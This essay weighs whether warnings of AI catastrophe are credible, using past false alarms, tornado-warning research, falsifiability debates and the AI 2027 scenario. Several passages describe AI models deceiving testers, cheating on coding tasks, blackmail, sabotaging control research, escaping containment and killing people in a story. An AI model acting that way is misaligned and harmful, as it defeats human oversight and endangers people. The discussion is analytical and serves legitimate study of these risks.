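Ball's article also includes the complaint that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. Sceptics often make a broader argument that people have predicted catastrophe before and it didn't come, so this one won't come either. This is a sensible rough rule, but it works only if the earlier warnings really failed and resemble the present one closely enough for their failure to matter. Three popular examples have little in common.

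**Paul Ehrlich's famines.** Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anybody started. There were terrible famines in the 1970s and 1980s, including in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, but they killed far fewer people than he had predicted. World population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production has grown faster than population.

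Ehrlich's prediction was wrong, and his defenders can't easily say that people averted the disaster by listening to him, because he had said it was too late to avert it. When his book appeared, farmers in India and Pakistan were also already growing the new wheat varieties that did much to raise harvests there.

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so engineers warned that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900. Forecasts ranged from wrong bills to failures of banks, power grids and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by the usual estimates, and very little happened on 1 January 2000. There were some failures. For example, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

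The reply that people averted the disaster is much stronger for the Y2K bug. Anybody could demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, and programmers fixed it. Sceptics answer that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less and also had few problems. That suggests some of the money was wasted, though these countries also benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired. The engineers' basic warning was right, but the wilder forecasts may well have been wrong even if nobody had acted.

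In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. Many journalists reported that the company thought the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

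GPT-2 did little harm, and in hindsight the caution looks excessive. But OpenAI had only claimed that harm was possible and taken a temporary precaution, so it had made no prediction that could fail. People later used stronger models for most of the purposes on OpenAI's list. Sceptics do have one good reason to cite this case, because Amodei helped create GPT-2 and is still giving warnings, which makes it part of his record. The scored record of AI forecasters would be even better evidence, whereas Ehrlich's famine predictions are almost no evidence of how reliable Amodei is.

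"People acted on the warning" is a convenient excuse for a forecaster whose prediction failed. Anyone who uses it honestly has to show that people did act and that their actions were enough to prevent the harm. The repair of old software meets this test, as does the international agreement to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but Ehrlich's warnings do not.

Judging warnings fairly by their track record means counting false reassurances as well as false alarms. A British factory inspector reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Someone who dismissed every health warning of the twentieth century would have been right about some of them, but would have remained exposed to asbestos.

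Nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction that anyone can check will have failed. This would be true whether past dangers were negligible or humanity was extremely lucky, so the unbroken record of failure is much weaker evidence against these predictions than it looks. The point doesn't help Ehrlich, because many people would have survived the famines he predicted and could have confirmed them. It doesn't support Coxon either, because it applies equally to a street preacher's prediction of extinction and an AI researcher's.

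### How many alarms were false?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms. The agency's first volume, published in 2001, had covered only hazards on which people acted too late. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

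Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm. They checked each one against reviews by international panels or national agencies, or against scientific journals if there were no such reviews. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken action and scientists could later say with high confidence that the suspected risk didn't exist.

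| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulators acted on a false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

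Four false alarms out of 88 is a startling result, but it depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and British parents acted on it by not vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count here because no government restricted the vaccine. Among the cases with a clear verdict, 28 risks were real and 4 were false. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false too, there would be 28 real risks and 15 false alarms. That assumption is too harsh, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

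Most of the cases came from a handful of books by critics who thought that society overreacts to such scares. The critics presumably picked examples they considered embarrassing, yet nearly a third were real risks. But a list chosen this way can't show what share of all warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that these critics were often wrong about which alarms were false. None of the 88 cases concerned human extinction.

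One of the four confirmed false alarms shows that a reasonable warning can turn out to be wrong. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, similar to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. New strains had always led to major epidemics. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, although one member of an earlier advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic.

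About 40 million Americans got the vaccine, and the pandemic never came. By mid-December health officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was clearly wrong, given what people knew at the time. A precaution against a disaster with a 20% chance of happening will be unnecessary four times out of five, but it may still be worth taking.

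### What false alarms do to behaviour

Even a reasonable false alarm may make people ignore the next warning. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because they are frequent and about three-quarters are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that are false). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. The natural explanation is that people there had stopped taking shelter, but casualty figures don't show how people responded to the warnings.

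For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. They estimated that the odds of acting were about 18% lower where the ratio was ten percentage points higher.

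People didn't seem to know how many false alarms they had. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings were false. Their ratings didn't predict what they did either. If false alarms were making people complacent, they were apparently doing so without people noticing. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in some other way that the researchers didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their result, and only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part.

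Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find the effect in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who *believed* that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. The study used four surveys with 4,162 participants, many more than Trainor's team interviewed, so the disagreement is hard to dismiss. Together, these studies make it plausible that false alarms somewhat reduce people's response to warnings, but they don't establish by how much or why.

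Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence. But when American forecasters raised their threshold for a warning, they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

People who warn about AI face a similar choice. If Coxon's colleagues are wrong about this decade, the public may be less willing to heed a better-founded warning in the next. Yet even if Hubinger's estimate were exactly 10% and accurate, there would be a 90% chance that people in 2036 remember it as a false alarm.

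American officials advise people to take shelter as soon as they receive a tornado warning, even though most warnings are false. That advice is easy to justify because the precaution is a short wait in the basement, whereas a temporary ban on improving AI models would be much more disruptive.

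## The argument that untestable warnings are not science

Anyone who asks the public to accept a ban on improving AI models will soon hear that there is no science behind the warning. Some critics think there can't be any, because nothing that happens could show the warning to be wrong. Their argument has four steps:

1. A scientific claim must be falsifiable, which means that some observation people could make would contradict it.
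2. No observation could contradict the claim that AI will destroy humanity.
3. So the claim isn't science.
4. So it shouldn't guide what people believe or what governments do.

### The critics' case

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, gave a short version of the argument on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used three language models to extract the podcast guests' arguments about AI and set them out premise by premise. In the paper's reconstruction, Andreessen said that arguments for existential risk from AI offer no testable hypotheses, predictive models or falsifiability, and that claims without these are religious speculation. He also said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He thought the warnings contradict themselves, because they describe an AI clever enough to destroy the world but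 so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule could send it off course. The language models added premises he had left unstated, such as that the destruction of humanity is an extraordinary claim. The reconstruction concludes that the warnings are unfounded speculation, and has no step about policy.

Two of Andreessen's complaints have little to do with testability. One is that the warnings contradict themselves. Self-contradictory warnings could be refuted without any observation, but there is no obvious contradiction here, because a system can be very good at reaching a goal that its makers specified badly. The other complaint, that the warnings lack extraordinary proof, is about how much evidence a warning needs, and it would apply to a testable warning too.

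Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare Andreessen's argument with one that Yudkowsky made on the same podcast. Yudkowsky said the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators, talk its way out of containment or get round security measures. According to the comparison, the two men disagree, among other things, about whether the warnings have any testable content. Disputes about existential risk seem to be more often about causes or forecasts, which accounted for about two-thirds of the basic disagreements across 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments. But the classification scheme has no separate category for disputes about what counts as evidence, so we can't use it to measure exactly how common Andreessen's objection is.

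Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a much fuller case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI systems trained by present methods will end up with preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

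Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also makes predictions about the weaker systems people have now. They accept that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence that already exists. But they call a theory of training "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what superintelligent systems will do. By their count, the book's main chapter on the subject devotes about 800 words to a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 to an invented AI company, but presents almost no research on real models.

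An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of bad behaviour by real models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human, so it doesn't support a theory of alien preferences.

Millions of people use chatbots every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly talk is weak evidence of friendly motives, because companies repeatedly trained the models to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues think this reply makes Yudkowsky and Soares's theory compatible with any behaviour. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models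 nor how easily companies would get them to behave well, and then claimed that their theory had fitted the facts all along.

They call this method closer to theology than to science and conclude that the book is a poor guide for public policy, taking all four steps. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, makes the religious comparison more gently. He writes that going to a conference on advanced AI as a sceptic is like attending a service of another faith, though he thinks the people there are sincere.

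Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that the futures in them "can neither be proven or disproven", and that people can only judge how plausible they are. Many of the papers assumed that machines would become conscious or self-aware without showing how. Almost none discussed what the development of AI depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, similarly criticises computer scientists. According to the university, he thinks they focus so much on how AI works that they are bad at placing it in its social and historical context.

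### What Popper asked for

The idea that science must be falsifiable comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who set it out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He had noticed that followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain any behavior. They could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove he dares to commit a crime, and that a man who jumps in to save the child also feels inferior and needs to prove he dares to attempt a rescue. Because the theory fits both actions equally well, it can't predict which one a man will take.

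Popper wanted to separate science from other kinds of thinking, but he didn't say that everything outside science is false or worthless. Philosophers believed in atoms for more than two thousand years before anyone could test the idea, and Popper thought such speculation had helped science. So even on his account, a warning that isn't science may be true.

He also knew that evidence can confirm some statements but never refute them. One sighting would confirm that a white raven exists, but a lifetime of seeing only black ravens couldn't prove that there isn't one. A bare "could" is often a claim of this sort. Finding a workable route to extinction would confirm that there is one, but no number of failed routes, including the three that Vermeer's team examined at RAND, can show that there is none.

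Software companies have the same problem with security holes. Testing can never prove that a large program has none, yet few people would call it unscientific to suspect one, and companies pay people to look for them.

A prediction with a deadline, such as "AI will kill everyone by 2030", is easy to falsify, because it is false if anyone is still alive in 2031. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also falsifiable in principle, since somebody could build a superintelligence and see whether everyone dies. Popper thought scientific predictions normally have this if-then form. The experiment would kill everyone if the claim is true, which is a good reason not to run it but not a flaw in the claim's logic.

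People who disagree about dates can bet on them. When a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against AI transforming the world soon. Another was interested, but pointed out that winnings would be worthless after such a transformation. They discussed having the sceptic pay first and collect about twice as much, plus investment returns, if the world is still normal at the end of 2034.

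Probabilities raise a different problem, because no result strictly refutes them. A fair coin will land heads 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations. This works for coins, which people can toss as often as they like, but Hubinger's estimate concerns an event that can happen only once. Humanity's survival until 2036 would favour an estimate of 1% over one of exactly 10% by a factor of only 1.1 (99 ÷ 90).

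Finally, scientists never test a theory on its own. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, rather than that Newton's laws were wrong, and calculated where the planet had to be. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at Le Verrier's position and found Neptune within a degree of it. The original calculation of Uranus's path had depended on both Newton's laws and an assumption about how many planets there were, and the assumption was wrong.

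A test of an AI model also depends on assumptions, for example that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Someone who dislikes the result can always blame an assumption instead of the theory.

A rule strict enough to reject AI warnings for any of these reasons would also reject weather forecasts and Newton's laws. Barnett and colleagues ask, more reasonably, that results from present systems be able to count against the theory.

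### Which parts of the warning people can test

Some critics who call the warnings untestable also cite evidence against them. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we don't see this. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, contrasts the risk of superintelligence with falsifiable risks, such as job losses. But he also argues that sixty years without a machine that keeps improving itself should make people more sceptical of the danger.

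Bareis and colleagues think nobody can disprove these futures, yet they cite the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that slowing hardware progress makes runaway improvement unlikely. If slow progress is evidence against the danger, fast progress must be evidence for it. These critics are reasoning sensibly, but they are treating at least parts of the warning as testable. El Louadi's evidence dates from November 2025, so somebody needs to check it again as the systems change.

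It helps to split the warning into the claims that a typical argument for it needs.

| Claim | What would count against it | Can anyone check in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will build AI far more capable than people | Progress stalls for years despite heavy investment | Yes, if the claim has a date |
| Capable systems will deceive their testers | More capable systems turn out to be no more deceptive, even when deception would pay | Partly, since testers may miss skilled deception |
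| Training will not remove this | Training removes deception, and it doesn't return in new situations | Largely, on present systems |
| Safety methods that work on weaker systems will fail on much stronger ones | The methods keep working on each new system | Only up to the strongest system so far |
| A system beyond human control would be able to kill everyone | Competent people search hard and find no workable route | Only for routes that somebody has thought of |

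Deception is hard to test because a model that shows no sign of it may be honest or may be deceiving the testers too well. No test of behaviour can refute the claim that capable systems will deceive *perfectly*. But testers can check weaker claims, for example by giving a series of increasingly capable models the same opportunity to cheat while secretly monitoring them. If the stronger models cheated less and less, that would count against the warning, though the evidence would be weaker if there were signs that the models had noticed the monitoring.

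Testing whether training removes deception raises a similar worry, because training might only teach a model to hide it better. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by building a particular deception into a model, training the model to behave well, and then checking whether the deception is still there. They know what to look for because they put it there. Researchers have run such experiments, and the results could have been evidence against the warning.

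The hardest claim to test is that methods which work on weaker systems will fail on much stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but that the ideas have to work afterwards on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is neither easy to switch off nor able to take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them.

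A long middle stage would give more chances to test each safety method on a slightly stronger system. A method that survived ten such steps would deserve more trust than one that had survived two. But nobody can safely test the step to a system that could kill everyone if the method failed. How much we can infer about that step from the earlier successes depends on how similar the systems are, and people can reasonably disagree about this.

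One commenter on the forum defended the warnings by saying that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so the arguments have to be logical rather than empirical. In his view, if he can think of a deceptive strategy that current models can't carry out, that is reason enough to worry that later ones will. This supports the claim that the behaviour is possible, but we can learn little from it about how likely the behaviour is, which depends on what training produces. He also complained that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. That complaint is fair, and critics who demand evidence from present systems should say what sort of experiment would satisfy them.

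If an argument needs all five claims, evidence against one is evidence against the argument, but another argument may not need that claim. A different commenter thought Barnett and colleagues had attacked a weak version of the case, because an AI doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous. A single human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster, just by having selfish preferences and the power to act on them. Another reader replied that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Both have a point, because evidence that models have humanlike motives would badly damage the book's theory but wouldn't show that a superintelligent AI is safe.

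### When defenders explain everything away

Even when a theory is falsifiable in principle, its defenders can explain away every result that counts against it. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing this, and splitting the warning into parts doesn't answer that accusation.

In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such cases. He argued that scientists always protect their central ideas by changing the assumptions around them, and that they may do so if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. Le Verrier easily passes this test, because he told astronomers where to look. Lakatos thought that Marxists failed it, because they had expected revolution to come first in the most industrialised countries and explained afterwards why it had come in Russia.

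Yudkowsky and Soares assume that friendly chatbots may only be playing a role. By Lakatos's standard, this assumption is respectable if they can say in advance when the chatbots will stop being friendly. They can point to the bad behaviour in their appendix, but one commenter argued that people shouldn't credit Yudkowsky with predicting failures of this sort, because researchers had known about them for years. In 1998, before Yudkowsky's research institute existed, researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. This is a good precedent for a model that cheats on coding tasks, but not much of one for a model that resorts to blackmail.

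It can be reasonable to treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence and hostile behaviour as strong evidence. If a sincere model gives friendly answers 99.9% of the time and a model with hidden hostile motives does so 99% of the time, the sincere model is only about 1.01 times as likely to give a friendly answer, but the hostile model is ten times as likely to give a hostile one. The friendly answer must still count slightly towards sincerity. Anyone who thinks it counts for nothing, or that it only shows how well the model is hiding, has stopped exposing the theory of hidden hostility to evidence against it.

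The cookie comparison is misleading in one respect. We trust a colleague's cookies because we have met many colleagues and hardly any of them poison people, and because nobody trained this colleague to seem generous. We have no such experience with machines more capable than us. But Barnett and colleagues are right that the possibility of a hostile motive is not evidence for it. Anyone who suspects such a motive needs another reason, such as a good theory of how training works.

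Yudkowsky and Soares base their theory partly on a comparison with evolution, which gave humans tastes that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison because evolution can change only genes, while training adjusts all the numbers that determine what a model does. They therefore expect models to turn out roughly as their makers trained them. A commenter replied that developers choose a fairly simple rule for scoring and adjusting the model, not the individual numbers, and have little fine control over the result. The two sides disagree about how well people can predict a model's behaviour from its training, and researchers can investigate that now.

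The critics' own theory may also be able to explain any result. Barnett and colleagues think the evidence fits "human drives" better than alien ones. But people have done almost every bad thing a chatbot could do, so it is hard to think of misconduct that wouldn't fit. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that current models do behave in alien ways when given strange prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. Barnett and colleagues answer that such prompts show little about how a superintelligence would behave in normal conditions. They may be right, but they too are defending a theory against a result that doesn't fit it.

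Before the next generation of models arrives, both sides could make themselves more credible by naming the results that would change their minds. Bareis and colleagues found that papers about a sudden loss of control were unclear about which signs to watch for. They also cite Yudkowsky's suggestion that clear evidence of human-level AI might appear only within two years of its arrival. Evidence that late would still be a test, but would leave people little time to act on the result.

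### Questions of fact that science can't answer

Nobody can test the whole warning before the event, but that alone is not a reason to ignore it. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-science" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science can't answer. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation causes mutations. He calculated that detecting a 0.5% rise in the mutation rate of mice, with the usual 95% confidence, would require about eight billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. To measure it directly, engineers might have to run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

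Governments still had to set limits on radiation and decide whether to license reactors. They reasoned from what scientists could measure, such as the effects of larger doses and the failure rates of pumps and valves. Weinberg thought that scientists had a duty to say which questions science could not answer, and that the public had a right to take part in decisions that depended on those questions.

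The question of whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is trans-scientific in much the same way. It has a true answer, but nobody can safely do the experiment that would reveal it. The evidence about AI is also much weaker. Radiation scientists already knew that large doses cause mutations and were asking about smaller ones, while AI researchers have to reason from less capable systems to ones more capable than any they have seen.

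Calling a claim trans-scientific doesn't make it credible either, since people can apply the word to baseless predictions too. Critics have good reason to want a filter, because, as Salvaggio puts it, "pure speculation is bound only by the limits of the imagination", and governments can't prepare for every imaginable disaster. He would have governments work out which harms are most likely. That is a better filter than falsifiability, because it lets officials use evidence about parts of a warning when they can't test the whole. It might still exclude extinction by AI, but only after someone has looked at the evidence.

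Requiring claims to be falsifiable would also rule out confident denials of the risk. Only human extinction could disprove the claim that AI will never destroy humanity, and nobody would be left to observe it. By the critics' rule, that claim is less scientific than "AI will kill everyone by 2030", which will be disproved if people are still alive after that year. Georgia Tech made a similar denial when it announced Mueller's research under a headline that began "All-Powerful AI Isn't an Existential Threat".

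Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They argue that OpenAI made its language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and correcting them, and they expect that people can make later systems safe in the same way. That is reasonable to expect of the next few models. But they can't test whether it holds for a superintelligence, which doesn't exist, any more than Yudkowsky and Soares can test their own claim.

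A sceptic can avoid this difficulty by saying only that nobody has shown the warning to be true. This position is consistent and leaves open who should bear the burden of proof when governments make policy. But a sceptic who takes it doesn't know whether AI will destroy humanity, so can't reassure anybody that it won't.

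## Predictions, scenarios and conditional forecasts

People who warn about AI tend to give a probability, make a claim that begins with "if", or tell a story about how things might go. Hardly any of them have said something as easy to disprove as "AI will kill everyone by 2030". Critics who treat all three kinds of claim as predictions will find failures that aren't there. Authors who switch between the three can also escape blame when a claim does fail.

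### What would prove each one wrong

| Kind of statement | Example | What would show that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: something will happen, whatever else does | AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030 | Anybody is alive in 2031 |
| Forecast: a probability for a defined event by a stated date | There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2030 | No single outcome, but a long run of 10% forecasts is wrong if the events happen much more or less than a tenth of the time |
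| Conditional forecast: a probability for one event on the assumption that another has occurred | If a company builds a superintelligence by the end of 2028, there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2030 | The same, but only cases in which the condition held count |
| Scenario: a detailed account of one way events could unfold | A company builds a superintelligence in 2027, it hides its aims, and in 2030 it releases a deadly disease | It depends on what the author claims about the story |

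A scenario, like a war novel, isn't mistaken just because its events never happened. It can be mistaken only if its author also claims, for example, that it is possible, that it is the most likely course of events, or that its dates are about right. Readers therefore learn little from being told that something is a scenario unless they know which claim comes with it.

In a 1948 lecture on prediction and prophecy in the social sciences, Popper explained that scientists get unconditional predictions by combining their usual conditional, or if-then, predictions with an observation that the condition holds. For example, a doctor who knows that scarlet fever causes a rash, and finds that a patient has scarlet fever, can predict that the patient will develop a rash.

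Popper attacked prophecies, by which he meant unconditional claims about the long-term course of history, such as Marx's claim that capitalism would end in revolution. He thought scientists could make long-term unconditional predictions only about systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Unlike a society, the solar system has very little to disturb it, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries in advance. Popper argued elsewhere that nobody can scientifically predict the growth of knowledge, since anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it.

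This is a strong objection to Coxon's statement that AI models "will soon be superhuman systems", because that depends on future discoveries, investment and laws. It is weaker against a forecast based on a trend. Engineers in 1975 didn't know how they would make computer chips twenty years later, but those who expected the number of transistors on a chip to keep doubling about every two years were roughly right.

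The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional forecast, so a reader can't use it to predict whether she will be alive in 2031 unless she also knows whether anyone will build superintelligence.

### The climate precedent

Climate scientists faced this problem decades ago, because future warming depends partly on how much coal and oil people decide to burn. The IPCC therefore separates projections from predictions. A projection estimates how the climate would change if emissions followed a particular path, whereas a prediction estimates what will happen. In 2000 the panel published 40 emissions scenarios based on four broad storylines about population, trade and technology, and declined to say which were more likely.

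A year later it used some of these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, complained in *Nature* that policymakers couldn't judge the danger from such a range without probabilities. If the experts refused to supply them, he argued, other people would make up their own. These could differ a lot. Someone who assumes every value in the range is equally likely will infer a 30% chance of more than 4.5°C, while someone who assumes the middle is most likely, with the probability falling steadily to zero at both ends, will infer 17%.

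Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, disagreed in the same journal. They said that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments, and nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Each scenario was also a set of linked "what if" assumptions, so people couldn't combine population figures from one with technology from another and count the results to get probabilities. They feared that made-up probabilities would look like expertise and hide the uncertainty.

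Schneider seems to have been right about the readers, at least. Leaving out probabilities didn't stop people from treating a later scenario as a prediction. That scenario, RCP8.5, is a very high emissions path in which the world burns enormous amounts of coal. It was near the top of the range in the literature, but many scientists and journalists presented it as "business as usual", as the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* in 2020.

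### The arithmetic of conditions and stories

Suppose that *A* is AI killing everyone by the end of 2030, and *B* is a company building a superintelligence by the end of 2028. The probability of *A* is then

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

where P(A | B) means the probability of *A* if *B* happens. Imagine two people who both think that extinction has a 30% chance if *B* happens and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. One of them gives *B* a 40% chance, so her forecast of extinction is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 0.1%, or about 12%. The other gives *B* a 1% chance, and his forecast is about 0.4%. She thinks extinction is thirty times as likely as he does, although they agree completely about how dangerous a superintelligence would be. If they spend the evening arguing about whether it would be friendly, they are wasting their time.

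A scenario comes true only if each of its many steps happens, so it can be unlikely even when every step is likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

People find a detailed scenario more convincing, even though adding details can't make it more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities on average, which can't be right, because the second scenario includes the first.

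Sceptics can misuse the same multiplication. An unlikely story doesn't show that its ending is unlikely, because other stories may end the same way. Five mutually exclusive routes to extinction, each with an 11% chance, would add up to a 55% chance of extinction. Nobody can predict the moves a grandmaster will use to beat a beginner, but it is easy to predict who will win. That comparison supports a warning about AI only if most routes lead to the same ending. Chess players know from millions of games that grandmasters beat beginners, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

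The result also depends on the 80% assumed for each step. Anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps and giving each one slightly too low a probability. If each step has a 95% chance instead, the ten-step story has about a 60% chance.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, and Lifland is a superforecaster. They first ran more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

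In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, comes close to automating coding in early 2027, and China steals its AI model. OpenBrain's AI then does the research to build better AI, which reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research on controlling it, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and humanity survives. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wrote two endings partly because one alone might have made them look more confident than they were.

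*AI 2027* described its own status differently in different places. The website summary, as copied to the Effective Altruism Forum by a reader called Manuel, called the story "our best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. The first footnote, as a commenter quoted it in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was more cautious. It said that the story showed "something like our mode" and that the authors' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was somewhat later. AGI here means, roughly, AI that is better than the top human experts at almost all mental work.

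In *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post announcing the project, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no". He suggested thinking of AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of the futures they considered were slower.

The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. The two can be far apart. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is an 80% chance that AGI comes later. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* explains why delays push the median back. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance, a story made up of the most likely events would include none of them. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens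 is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Lifland told AXRP that the team worried about making the story too normal, and that perhaps they should have included more surprises. But any particular surprise would have been very unlikely, and critics would have seized on it.

When the team began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The team did not change the story's timeline, partly because, as Alexander put it, changing it "would be annoying". Lifland's median at publication was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035.

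The ending was uncertain too. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers didn't intend) is less than 50% likely to kill all humans, and that many of the story's authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. He gave only a 10–20% chance to the specific goals the AI has in the story. So the story wasn't a prediction that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and some of its authors doubted that AI would do so even if it took over.

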